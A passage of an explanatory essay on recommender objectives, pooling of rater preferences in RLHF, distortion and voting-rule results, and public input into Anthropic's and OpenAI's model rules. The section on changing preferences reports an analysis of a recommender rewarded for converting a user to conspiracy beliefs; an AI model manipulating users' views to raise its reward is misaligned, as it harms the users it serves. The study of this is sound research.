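The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the participant's political opponents (by 0.24). They also left participants feeling worse about those opponents. Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18).

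Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by stated preferences. They scored each participant's roughly twenty tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common in both feeds.

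Milli and colleagues cite a survey in which American adults said that platforms amplify hostile content and should not do so. A person can hold this view and still enjoy seeing her opponents mocked, much as people approved of self-sacrificing cars that they would not buy. A recommender that maximises individual satisfaction would show her the mockery she enjoys, regardless of her view that platforms should not amplify it.

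The researchers also tried using hostility to break ties. When a reader wanted two tweets equally, the feed showed the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Ties were common because there were only three possible scores, so the researchers could add a second goal without overriding any stated preference, as in the kidney exchange. But they chose that goal themselves and could not have derived it from readers' answers about their own feeds.

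The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had selected half of them. Polite tweets from the other side may have been rare among them, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. Nobody used the simulated feed, so its effect on people over time is unknown.

Asking users about their values, rather than about individual posts, gives similar results for engagement-based ranking. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) reported with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their own values (an average correlation of 0.302), while the values that the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with their own (−0.150). The conflict was stronger for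 Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041).

The researchers suggest that some users, especially Democrats, reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm responds by showing them more. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This is plausible, but only about 65 of the 961 engagement events studied (6.8 per cent) were replies, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. They also ask whether a feed should follow the values of its designers, the average user or each individual. A feed that followed each individual's values could hide opponents' views, as the simulated Twitter feed did.

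### Ratings from a changed user

A recommender can change a user's preferences, although all these systems treat them as something to discover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He values the first one the system shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later one at +100. If leaving him alone earns nothing, ten conspiracy theories in a row earn −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A system rewarded with the sum of Bob's reactions, each valued when he has it, will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

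Carroll and colleagues argue that reinforcement-learning recommenders already have this kind of objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Replacing clicks with satisfaction ratings doesn't remove the problem, since Bob, once converted, would sincerely give the videos 5 stars. Planning only one step ahead would protect him in this example, but they show that a short horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

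The designer could instead judge everything by Bob's original preferences. The system would then have no incentive to change his views, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many situations the best action is to do nothing.

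They also point out that a welcome change can produce the same numbers. A beginner may hate the first month of violin lessons and later be glad that someone pushed her to continue. A designer can't tell her case from Bob's by their ratings alone, and has to judge which influences are legitimate.

There is little evidence so far that feeds change people this much. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months. The higher ratings in Google's month-long test are more likely due to better recommendations than to altered tastes. A longer experiment could test for altered tastes by having users of the old and new systems rate the same set of videos at the start and again after a year. If the two groups' ratings diverged, the new recommender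 would have changed what its users like.

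## One reward model for language-model raters who disagree

Video platforms can predict satisfaction separately for each user, but chatbot developers usually give each reply one score for all users. They do this through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the standard way to train language models on people's judgements. When raters disagree, that score determines whose preference prevails, often without anyone having chosen a rule for resolving the disagreement.

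### From comparisons to a policy

Training starts from a *reference model*, a language model that can already write fluent replies. Raters see a prompt with two replies and pick the better one. The developer pools their choices and fits a Bradley-Terry reward model, normally another language model that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a score r. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, and training adjusts it to maximise

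$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second penalizes the policy for differing from the reference model. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's replies. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. The penalty keeps the policy's replies similar to the ones raters judged, because the reward model's scores for unfamiliar text may be wrong.

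The best policy under this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by e^{r(y)/λ}, then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two replies, and one scores 1 point higher. With λ = 1, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring reply 73 per cent of the time. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.1, the same 1-point lead makes it do so more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

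Direct preference optimisation, the method that Kuaishou adapted for its videos, aims at the same policy.

### Why pooled scores follow the Borda count

Write p(a, b) for the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins. If the developer compares every pair equally often, the fitted scores are those that minimise

$$-\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b) \, \log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. At the minimum, a small change in r(a) cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to r(a) is zero. This gives

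$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The right-hand side is a's Borda count, the sum of its actual win rates against every other option. The left-hand side is the sum of the win rates the model predicts. The fitted model therefore matches every option's total, even if its predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

Suppose a scores higher than b. The model then predicts that a beats each of the remaining options more often than b does, and that a beats b more than half the time. So a's predicted total is higher than b's, and since predicted totals equal actual ones, a has the higher Borda count. By the same reasoning, options with equal scores have equal totals, so ranking by score and ranking by Borda count give the same order.

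The fit can be rough. For the hundred people who ranked policies A, B and C, the best-fitting scores predict that A beats B 53 per cent of the time, A beats C 62 per cent and B beats C 58 per cent. The real figures were 70, 45 and 75 per cent. Every prediction is about 17 points out, even though A's two percentages add up to 115 in both cases.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) for data with *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, her mood or the instructions she received. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give any option any score. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also credits work from 2009 for the link to Borda.

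Siththaranjan and colleagues use an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on college admissions to illustrate the problem. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

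### A mild majority against a strong minority

An example with two replies, x and y, shows how the loss arises. Each user assigns each reply a utility u between 0 and 1, and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The temperature, β, measures how decisive people are. At β = 5, a user who values one reply at 1 and the other at 0 picks her favourite 99.3 per cent of the time.

| Users | Utility of x | Utility of y | Chance of picking x |
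|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 88.1% |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Everyone, on average | 0.24 | 0.40 | 53.1% |

The reward model scores x about 0.12 higher than y, although y has the higher average utility. With a weak enough penalty, the policy will nearly always answer x.

The logistic curve causes this because it is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A gap of 0.4 in favour of x raises the chance of picking x 38 points above an even split. A gap of 1 in favour of y, two and a half times as large, lowers it only 49 points below. The larger group therefore contributes 0.6 × 38, or 23 points, in favour of x, and the smaller group 0.4 × 49, or 20 points, against it. If the curve were a straight line between its values at −1 and 1, x would win only 42 per cent of comparisons and the reward model would rank y first.

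More careful raters would make the problem worse. At β = 1, raters' choices are noisy enough to stay on the steep part of the curve, and y wins 53 per cent of comparisons. As β grows without limit, every rater always picks their favourite, and x wins 60 per cent.

### How bad the average can get

In the example, the best policy delivers an average utility of 0.40 and the trained one 0.24, a ratio of 1.67. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large this ratio can get. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest average utility of any permitted policy, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. They take the worst case over all populations, as the number of comparisons grows without limit. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best policy.

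They prove that if each user answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible replies. At β = 5, this is about 2.5.

The proof constructs a population whose answers carry no information about which reply is best. Suppose just under 20 per cent of users value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while the rest value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. At β = 5, the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, and every comparison between two replies splits 50–50. The special reply has an average utility of about 0.20 and the others about 0.08, but the data look the same whichever reply is special. A method using these data can do no better than choose at random, which will usually miss the special reply when there are many replies.

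Several answers from the same person would help, because a sophisticated method could detect that some users always pick one particular reply and choose among the others at random. Gölz and colleagues show that most reasonable voting rules don't use this information. Their bound still holds for any rule that gives little probability to an option that loses to every other option, however many comparisons each user makes.

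The table gives their results for β = 5. The last column shows the results of training with the penalty, which they treat as a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model.

| Method | No limit on movement | Limited movement |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least 2.53 | at least 2.53 |
| Standard training | above 2.53, at most 6.42 | can grow exponentially with β |
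| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |

### Why the penalty can make things worse

The exponential growth comes from a third reply that appears in most of the comparisons but that the policy can rarely give. Suppose 97 per cent of users value reply a at 0.2, b at 0 and the third reply, c, at 1, while 3 per cent value b at 1 and the other two at 0. At β = 5, a wins 3.2 per cent of its comparisons with c, and b wins 3.6 per cent because a few users strongly prefer it. If c appears in the data several hundred times as often as a or b, this small difference outweighs the direct comparisons between a and b, of which a wins 71 per cent, and the reward model scores b above a.

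That would be harmless if the policy could learn to answer c. But suppose the reference model almost never answers c, and the policy can't move far enough from the reference model to change this. The policy is then limited to a and b, and training leads it to answer b. Average utility is 0.03 instead of 0.194, less than a sixth as much.

Gölz and colleagues also show that standard training has no upper bound on distortion if the developer picks the two replies in each pair in a correlated way rather than independently. This matters for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare replies from two anonymous language models. The site ranks the models with the same Bradley-Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

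All these figures describe populations constructed to make the method fail, so they don't estimate how much utility any real chatbot loses. The exponential example also requires raters to judge replies very different from those the reference model usually gives. A developer can avoid this mismatch by drawing the pairs of replies from the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can then be.

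The model also assumes β is the same for everyone, so a user who answers slowly and carefully would appear to care more than one who clicks in a hurry. Even the 2.53 guarantee therefore holds only if people's hesitation reflects how much is at stake for them.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

*Nash learning from human feedback* uses a game between two policies instead of scoring each reply. Both policies reply to the same prompt, and the one whose reply raters are more likely to prefer wins. The aim of training is to find a policy that no permitted rival can beat more than half the time.

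A short argument explains why this reaches the best possible distortion. On the logistic curve, a gain in utility has the most effect near the middle and less towards the ends. Gölz and colleagues use this to bound any policy's chance of winning by the average utilities of the two policies. At β = 5, the bound is

$$P(\text{first wins}) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; 1.25\, U_{\text{first}} - 0.493\, U_{\text{second}}$$

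Let the first policy be the one from Nash learning and the second the best policy for average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is not negative. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times the Nash policy's. This bound holds with or without a limit on movement, because the game includes every policy within the limit.

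Standard training lacks this direct comparison. It favours the reply with the best overall record, which may lose to the reply with the highest average utility. The proof therefore has to compare both replies with the average reply, which applies the factor of 2.53 twice and gives 6.42.

Without a limit on movement, Nash learning is the same as *maximal lotteries*, a voting rule that can choose at random. For the hundred people with the majority cycle, it picks A 50 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent and C 40 per cent. Against this mixture, A, B and C each win exactly half of their contests. Total utility averages 18, compared with 11.5 for the Borda winner A.

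However, the rule does not change the outcome in the example of the mild majority and the strong minority. Because x beats y 53 per cent of the time, no other policy can beat one that always answers x, so Nash learning chooses that policy, as standard training does. This is consistent with the guarantee of 2.53, because the actual ratio is 1.67. Another drawback is that when there is a cycle, the chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Training is also more complicated, because the policy has to improve against an opponent that is improving too.

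### Overruling unanimous raters

A reward model can be judged by average utility, but social choice theory also uses axioms, such as the conditions in Arrow's theorem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests pooled reward models against two axioms. *Pareto optimality* is Arrow's condition that a unanimous preference must prevail. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the scores to match the majority's preference on every pair whenever some permitted reward function can do so.

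They consider *linear* reward functions, which score each reply as a fixed weighted sum of its features. They prove that a linear Bradley-Terry model fails both axioms, even if every rater ranks every reply.

An example with numbers and invented labels makes their construction easier to follow. Replies differ in detail and warmth. Sixty per cent of raters give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3. The other 40 per cent give detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0. Replies a, b and c each have a near-copy. The copies a′ and b′ are slightly less detailed than the originals, and c′ is slightly less detailed and slightly warmer than c.

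| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.54 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.28 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.005 |

Every rater prefers c′ to c, but the fitted model scores c′ lower because the rankings show only a 60–40 split for a over b, for b over c and for a over c. The best fit spaces these three replies about evenly, and detail alone is enough to do that. Warmth therefore gets a weight of only 0.02 and detail gets 0.26, although most raters care more about warmth. Misordering c′ and c hardly increases the loss because the two replies are so similar.

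For the same reason, the mistake hardly matters to the raters. The result shows that the method does not guarantee Pareto optimality, and Ge and colleagues stress that their work is theoretical. They also note that the Bradley-Terry model does satisfy it when scores are unrestricted. Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, but they too have to score replies that nobody has rated, so they cannot store a separate number for each reply.

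More flexible reward functions do not necessarily solve the problem. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that reward functions built from polynomials of limited degree also fail both axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues also found an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but correcting it does not change the result.

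Ge and colleagues propose a different rule. It counts how many other replies each reply beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the reply with the most majority wins that a linear reward function can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms, but it requires the majority's preference on every pair and assumes that each rater's ranking fits some linear function.

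Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They let each reply's score deviate from the linear function and look for the smallest deviations that satisfy the axioms. These deviations can't be carried over to new replies, so the researchers also fit a linear function that balances the size of the deviations against the number of axiom violations. On one set of real human judgements, this function had 16 per cent fewer violations than the linear Bradley-Terry model. This modest gain doesn't show whether users would notice the difference.

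### The price of treating raters separately

The other alternatives stop treating all raters as one person. The 60 and 40 per cent who disagree about x and y show what each would deliver:

| Method | How often it answers x | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training or Nash learning, no penalty | 100% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Follow a randomly drawn rater | 53% | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
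| Max-min training | 71% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Highest average utility | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Personal reward models | to the 60% only | 0.40 | 1 | 0.64 |

*Max-min training*, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed for chatbots in 2024, sorts raters into groups, fits a reward model to each and maximises the reward of the worst-off group. In the example, it mixes the two replies so that both groups do equally well. The mixture would be the same if the second group were 1 per cent of users instead of 40, so a tiny group with unusual tastes can determine the policy. Raters' comparisons also fix only the differences between scores, so somebody has to decide what counts as zero for each group before the method can tell which is worse off.

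*Personal reward models* do best in the table because they involve no compromise between users. Gölz and colleagues mention methods that infer a user's preferences from her comparisons, including one that needs only a few examples from a new user. These methods suit matters of style, such as reply length, but they don't settle what a chatbot should do for other people. A user who wants instructions for a nerve agent would get a model that scores those instructions highly, regardless of everybody else's preferences.

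Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a compromise that needs no information about who the raters are. Their model predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of one number, and the range is wide when raters are likely to disagree. A cautious developer can then rank replies by the lowest score in each range.

They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others had judged which was less harmful. They used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

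| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, ranked by the bottom | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the bottom of the range roughly halved the failures and lowered helpfulness by two points. But it works by avoiding controversial replies, so it would probably also avoid an answer about contraception that most users want but a few strongly oppose.

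### What a randomly drawn rater would do

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, bring most of these methods into one framework. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two replies. A person's welfare is the utility she gains compared with a model that tosses a coin each time. If everybody's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, a single list of numbers, the *impact*, summarises everything the model does. It records how much of each feature the model's choices add on average. Person n's welfare is then

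$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi$$

where θ_n is her list of feature weights and ψ is the impact. Welfare depends on the model's parameters in a complicated way, but on the impact in a simple one. A developer can therefore look for the best achievable impact by linear optimisation, then work back to a model that produces it.

Their most surprising result is that pooled training gives each person the same expected welfare as a lottery that draws a rater at random for every question and follows her choice, provided the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. This differs from the finding that training gives x every time because the developer uses the scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model picks each reply as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, so x gets 53 per cent and y gets 47. With equal starting probabilities, a penalty weight of λ = 1 gives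 the same split. Lowering λ to 0.1 raises x's share to 78 per cent, and lowering it to 0.02 raises the share to almost 100. Much of the minority's loss therefore comes from optimising hard for the pooled scores, rather than from pooling itself.

The framework also makes it easy to set a floor under each person's welfare. The developer maximises total welfare on condition that nobody falls below the floor, which is equivalent to giving extra weight to those who otherwise would. If the developer sets the floor at the highest level that everybody can reach, the result is max-min training.

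Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies in the Community Alignment dataset. Some of them did worse than they would have with coin tosses, whether the model came from pooled training, the lottery or maximising total welfare. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, because a small number of people had wishes that conflicted with everyone else's. These results were calculated from fitted preferences described by 15 features, and nobody used the resulting chatbots. The developer also needs to know each person's preferences, and people who understood the floor would have a reason to overstate their complaints.

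### When it pays to exaggerate

Raters may misreport their preferences to influence the result, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is open to this. Suppose 60 raters rank three replies x, y, z and 40 rank them y, x, z. Reply x then gets 160 points and y gets 140. If the 40 falsely rank x below z, x drops to 120 and y wins. They risk nothing by lying, because z is still last and the policy will never produce it.

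Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the lottery removes this temptation if people always pick the reply they prefer. A rater who falsely reports preferring z to x makes the model give z more often when those are the two choices, so nobody can gain by misreporting. This protection disappears if the developer trains the model to give only the top-scoring reply instead of choosing in proportion to the votes.

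Raters who sometimes pick the reply they like less can still gain by exaggerating their preference. The 60 per cent who mildly prefer x pick it 88 per cent of the time. If they pick it every time, x's share rises from 53 to 60 per cent. The 40 per cent who strongly prefer y already pick it almost every time, so they can gain almost nothing by exaggerating. Exaggeration therefore helps the raters who care least, and if everybody does it, the result reflects only how many raters prefer each reply, not how strongly. A developer could hardly forbid it, because a rater who always picks the reply she likes better is following the instructions.

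One defence, which Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute to Kleine Buening and others, is to fit a separate model to each rater and take the median, which limits the influence of any extreme model. Another is to use the lottery deliberately and fix each rater's chance of selection in advance. A single model can at least approximately reproduce the lottery's expected effects, so the developer need not store thousands of models. In the worst case, the lottery can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. On the four real datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, the loss was limited, and smaller where people agreed more.

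### The case for pooling

A single Bradley-Terry model is appropriate when all raters have the same preferences and differ only through random error. This is roughly true when they compare a program that runs with one that crashes, or a correct sum with a wrong one. Pooling their comparisons then averages out mistakes that would remain if each rater were treated separately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled scores rank replies by average utility even when raters disagree, as long as people's departures from the average are independent from one reply to the next and equally spread for all replies. Some users may love a joke and others hate it, and the ranking will still be right if opinions about other replies vary in the same way. The condition fails for advice about the Pell Grant, which matters enormously to a few users and hardly at all to the rest, because most other advice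 divides users much less.

People often disagree about how much something matters rather than which way to decide. Wojtowicz and colleagues found mostly this kind of disagreement in the data on kidney allocation and food donation. In the Moral Machine and Community Alignment data, people more often wanted opposite things. Community Alignment is the closest of these datasets to chatbot training, so developers cannot assume that people usually agree. But its questions are not a random sample of what people ask chatbots, and everyday requests could divide users much less often.

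Pooling also makes better use of scarce data. Even the Moral Machine's voters probably gave too few answers for reliable individual models, and a chatbot user may give only one, which doesn't show how strongly she feels. A pooled model can learn from millions of answers, while a personal model has to rely on what similar users chose. A developer with a single model also has only one system to test for dangerous behaviour.

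Giving less weight to intense preferences can be an advantage because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be quite dangerous. The method that neglects poorer students also limits the influence of fanatics, and comparisons alone are not enough to distinguish the two groups.

These are good reasons to start with a pooled model, but not to discard the record of who gave which answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that without this record, changing how often each question appears in training cannot make the model match a different balance of the raters' views. A developer who has the record can reweight the answers to recover any weighted average of the raters' preferences, including one that gives fair weight to the 40 per cent.

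## Public input into the written rules of language models

A pooled reward model produces a score for each reply without an explanation, so members of the public cannot read its reasons and object to them. Some developers therefore also write down in ordinary language how their models should behave, and train the models to follow the text. Outsiders can read this text and help write it. Two companies have each sought input on their rules from about a thousand people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had participants propose rules and vote on them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had its participants rank chatbot replies, and its researchers inferred rules from the rankings.

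### Voting on rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The organisers wanted the sample to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region.

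Participants used Polis, a website that shows people short statements one at a time. They could agree, disagree or pass, and could add statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per person. Polis sorts people with similar voting records into groups. It found two groups here, although most statements had wide support.

The researchers used a score called *group-aware consensus* to decide which statements had enough support. It multiplies together the shares of each group that agree with a statement, with a small correction for groups in which few people voted. Suppose one group has 800 people and the other has 200. The first statement has the agreement of 90 per cent of the large group and 40 per cent of the small one, while the second has the agreement of 65 per cent of both. The first has more support overall, at 80 per cent to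 the second's 65, but the second ranks higher because its consensus score is 0.42 and the first's is 0.36.

This gives some protection to any minority that Polis can detect as a group, but only by making it easier for the minority to block statements. A statement that the small group cares about deeply but the large group rejects is no more likely to be adopted than under majority rule. Opposing statements about whether the AI should prioritize the common good or individual liberty lacked broad support, and the final text doesn't settle that question.

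### From a vote to a training signal

The final text, which Anthropic calls a constitution, was shaped by the organisers' choices as well as the votes. The organisers supplied some opening statements before anyone voted and removed submissions they judged hateful, nonsensical, off-topic or repetitive. They also set the minimum consensus score a statement needed, merged similar statements, and rewrote the results in a form the training method could use. A statement that the AI should not do something became, roughly, an instruction to choose the response that does it least.

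Rewriting a ban as a comparison changes its meaning slightly. Under a ban, a racist reply is unacceptable whatever the alternative. The rewritten principle only compares two replies, so if both are racist, training makes the milder one more likely.

The training method, *Constitutional AI*, has two stages. In the first, a language model drafts a reply, criticises it using one of the principles and revises it, and developers train the model on the revised replies. In the second, a model reads a prompt, two replies and a principle, and judges which reply fits the principle better. A reward model learns from these judgements, and reinforcement learning then works much as it does with human raters. The effect of public input on the reward therefore depends on how a language model interprets the principles.

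In the usual version of the method, each judgement uses a principle drawn at random. A principle that almost everyone supported therefore counts no more than one that barely qualified, and an idea that appears in two principles counts twice. Merging similar statements thus changes how much weight their shared idea gets. The training prompts also affect a principle's influence. For example, a principle about disabled users can have little effect on the model if few prompts involve disabled users.

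Huang and colleagues compared the resulting model with one trained in the same way on Anthropic's constitution, for which the company's staff had drawn on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The two texts shared about half of their ideas. The public text emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and described good behaviour more often than behaviour to avoid.

The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics and on ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves the answer open. It also tended to reframe contentious prompts positively where the other model refused.

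These results show that rules from the public need not make a model worse. They are weaker evidence that the participants got what they voted for, because a bias test measures something researchers chose in advance. To check whether they did, the organisers could show a new sample of Americans pairs of replies from the two models and ask which reply better follows the rules the first sample approved.

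### Rankings in place of votes

The 27 October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a *root* rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a *system* rule. Developers' instructions come next, then users'. *Guidelines* rank lowest, and the model drops them whenever the context calls for it. For example, if a user asks for a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies.

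OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compares the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their answers in their native language.

Participants saw between 5 and 20 invented prompts on subjects where people's values differ, each with four replies. The researchers generated three of the replies to reflect different realistic opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the replies, explained their choices and rated criteria for a good answer, without having to read the Spec. The prompts related to twelve sections of an earlier version of the Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) had introduced that version in February, with an emphasis on intellectual freedom.

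Asking participants to rank replies avoids a weakness of the Polis vote, in which people could approve a rule without seeing what it would make a chatbot say. But someone then has to infer the rule from the rankings. A participant who ranks a blunt reply first may want blunt replies in general, may want them only on that subject, or may have liked the reply for another reason.

### What the 80 per cent measures

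Since participants had ranked replies rather than rules, OpenAI needed a ranking that represented the Spec. It had the language model GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec and rank the same four replies. People agreed with this *Model Spec Ranker* about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

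OpenAI warns that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affects how it interprets the Spec. Its rankings could therefore match people's partly because of that training rather than because of the Spec. A simple control would be to have the same model rank the replies without the Spec. If its rankings still matched people's 75 per cent of the time, the Spec would account for only five of the 80 percentage points of agreement.

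The Spec is also open to interpretation. OpenAI gives the example that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could support several different rankings. The researchers looked for changes where the disagreements were largest, and a different ranker might have found those elsewhere.

### From disagreements to draft rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations and drafted changes to the Spec. The researchers then ran the ranker with each draft and kept the changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. One variant gave the reasoning model large batches of conversations and another gave it one at a time, but both variants produced many of the same proposals.

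In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes herself. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' explanations supported each change, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The researcher caught some things the automated version missed, including that participants would value a chatbot noticing indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a person can't read a million participants' responses this way.

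The automated test can't show whether a rewording raises agreement because it expresses what people want or because it happens to push this ranker in the right direction. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to participants, so it can't be sure the proposals match what people meant.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguishes clarifications of existing principles from changes of principle, and says it is less likely to adopt a change to a rule with a higher level of authority. Reviewers also considered safety policy, product plans already under way and risks the survey could not reveal. Two outside summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the main outcomes. The last column shows the rule in the Spec two months later.

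| Subject | Decision in August 2025 | Rule on 27 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clarification adopted | Allowed, whatever the topic, party or politician |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted, despite support from many participants, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting | Banned at root level |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, despite support from a large share of participants, until further research and product work | Banned at system level, except in contexts such as art, science and news |

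The adopted change is modest. According to OwnYourAI, the earlier wording already allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording makes explicit that the audience must be broad and that the subject doesn't matter. It settles doubtful cases in favour of answering, but OpenAI did not concede anything it had opposed.

### The Spec after the survey

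OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the public input with several improvements to the Spec in September 2025. The notes on the next three updates, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, do not mention the public input and mostly describe new guidance on mental health, emotional reliance and teenage users. The October version includes an example in which the assistant criticises "conversion therapy" as pseudoscientific. The example falls in an area where participants and the ranker disagreed, but it may have another origin.

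OpenAI soon announced a change on erotica that participants had supported. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, reported on 19 October that the company's chief executive had said ChatGPT would soon generate erotica for verified adults. The Spec published eight days later still contained the restriction. The announcement can't be credited to the survey, because many users and developers had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first version of the Spec in May 2024.

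According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several regular inputs, along with problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. Because the public has no vote on the text, it has less control than in the Polis vote, where the organisers did a lot of editing but used a consensus score to decide which statements to keep.

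OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping the final decision. In one of the Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks for help rethinking his vote. The assistant should give him general arguments for the other candidate but not arguments tailored to him, because anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they want to influence. A survey participant judging that one conversation sees a man who wants help and a chatbot that holds back, but not the thousands of other users who create the danger.

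Even an adopted rule may take time to affect what people see. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec up to about three months ahead of its models' behaviour. It also says training can fail to teach a rule, or teach it in a way that does not hold up in unfamiliar situations.

### CoVal and the reasons behind rankings

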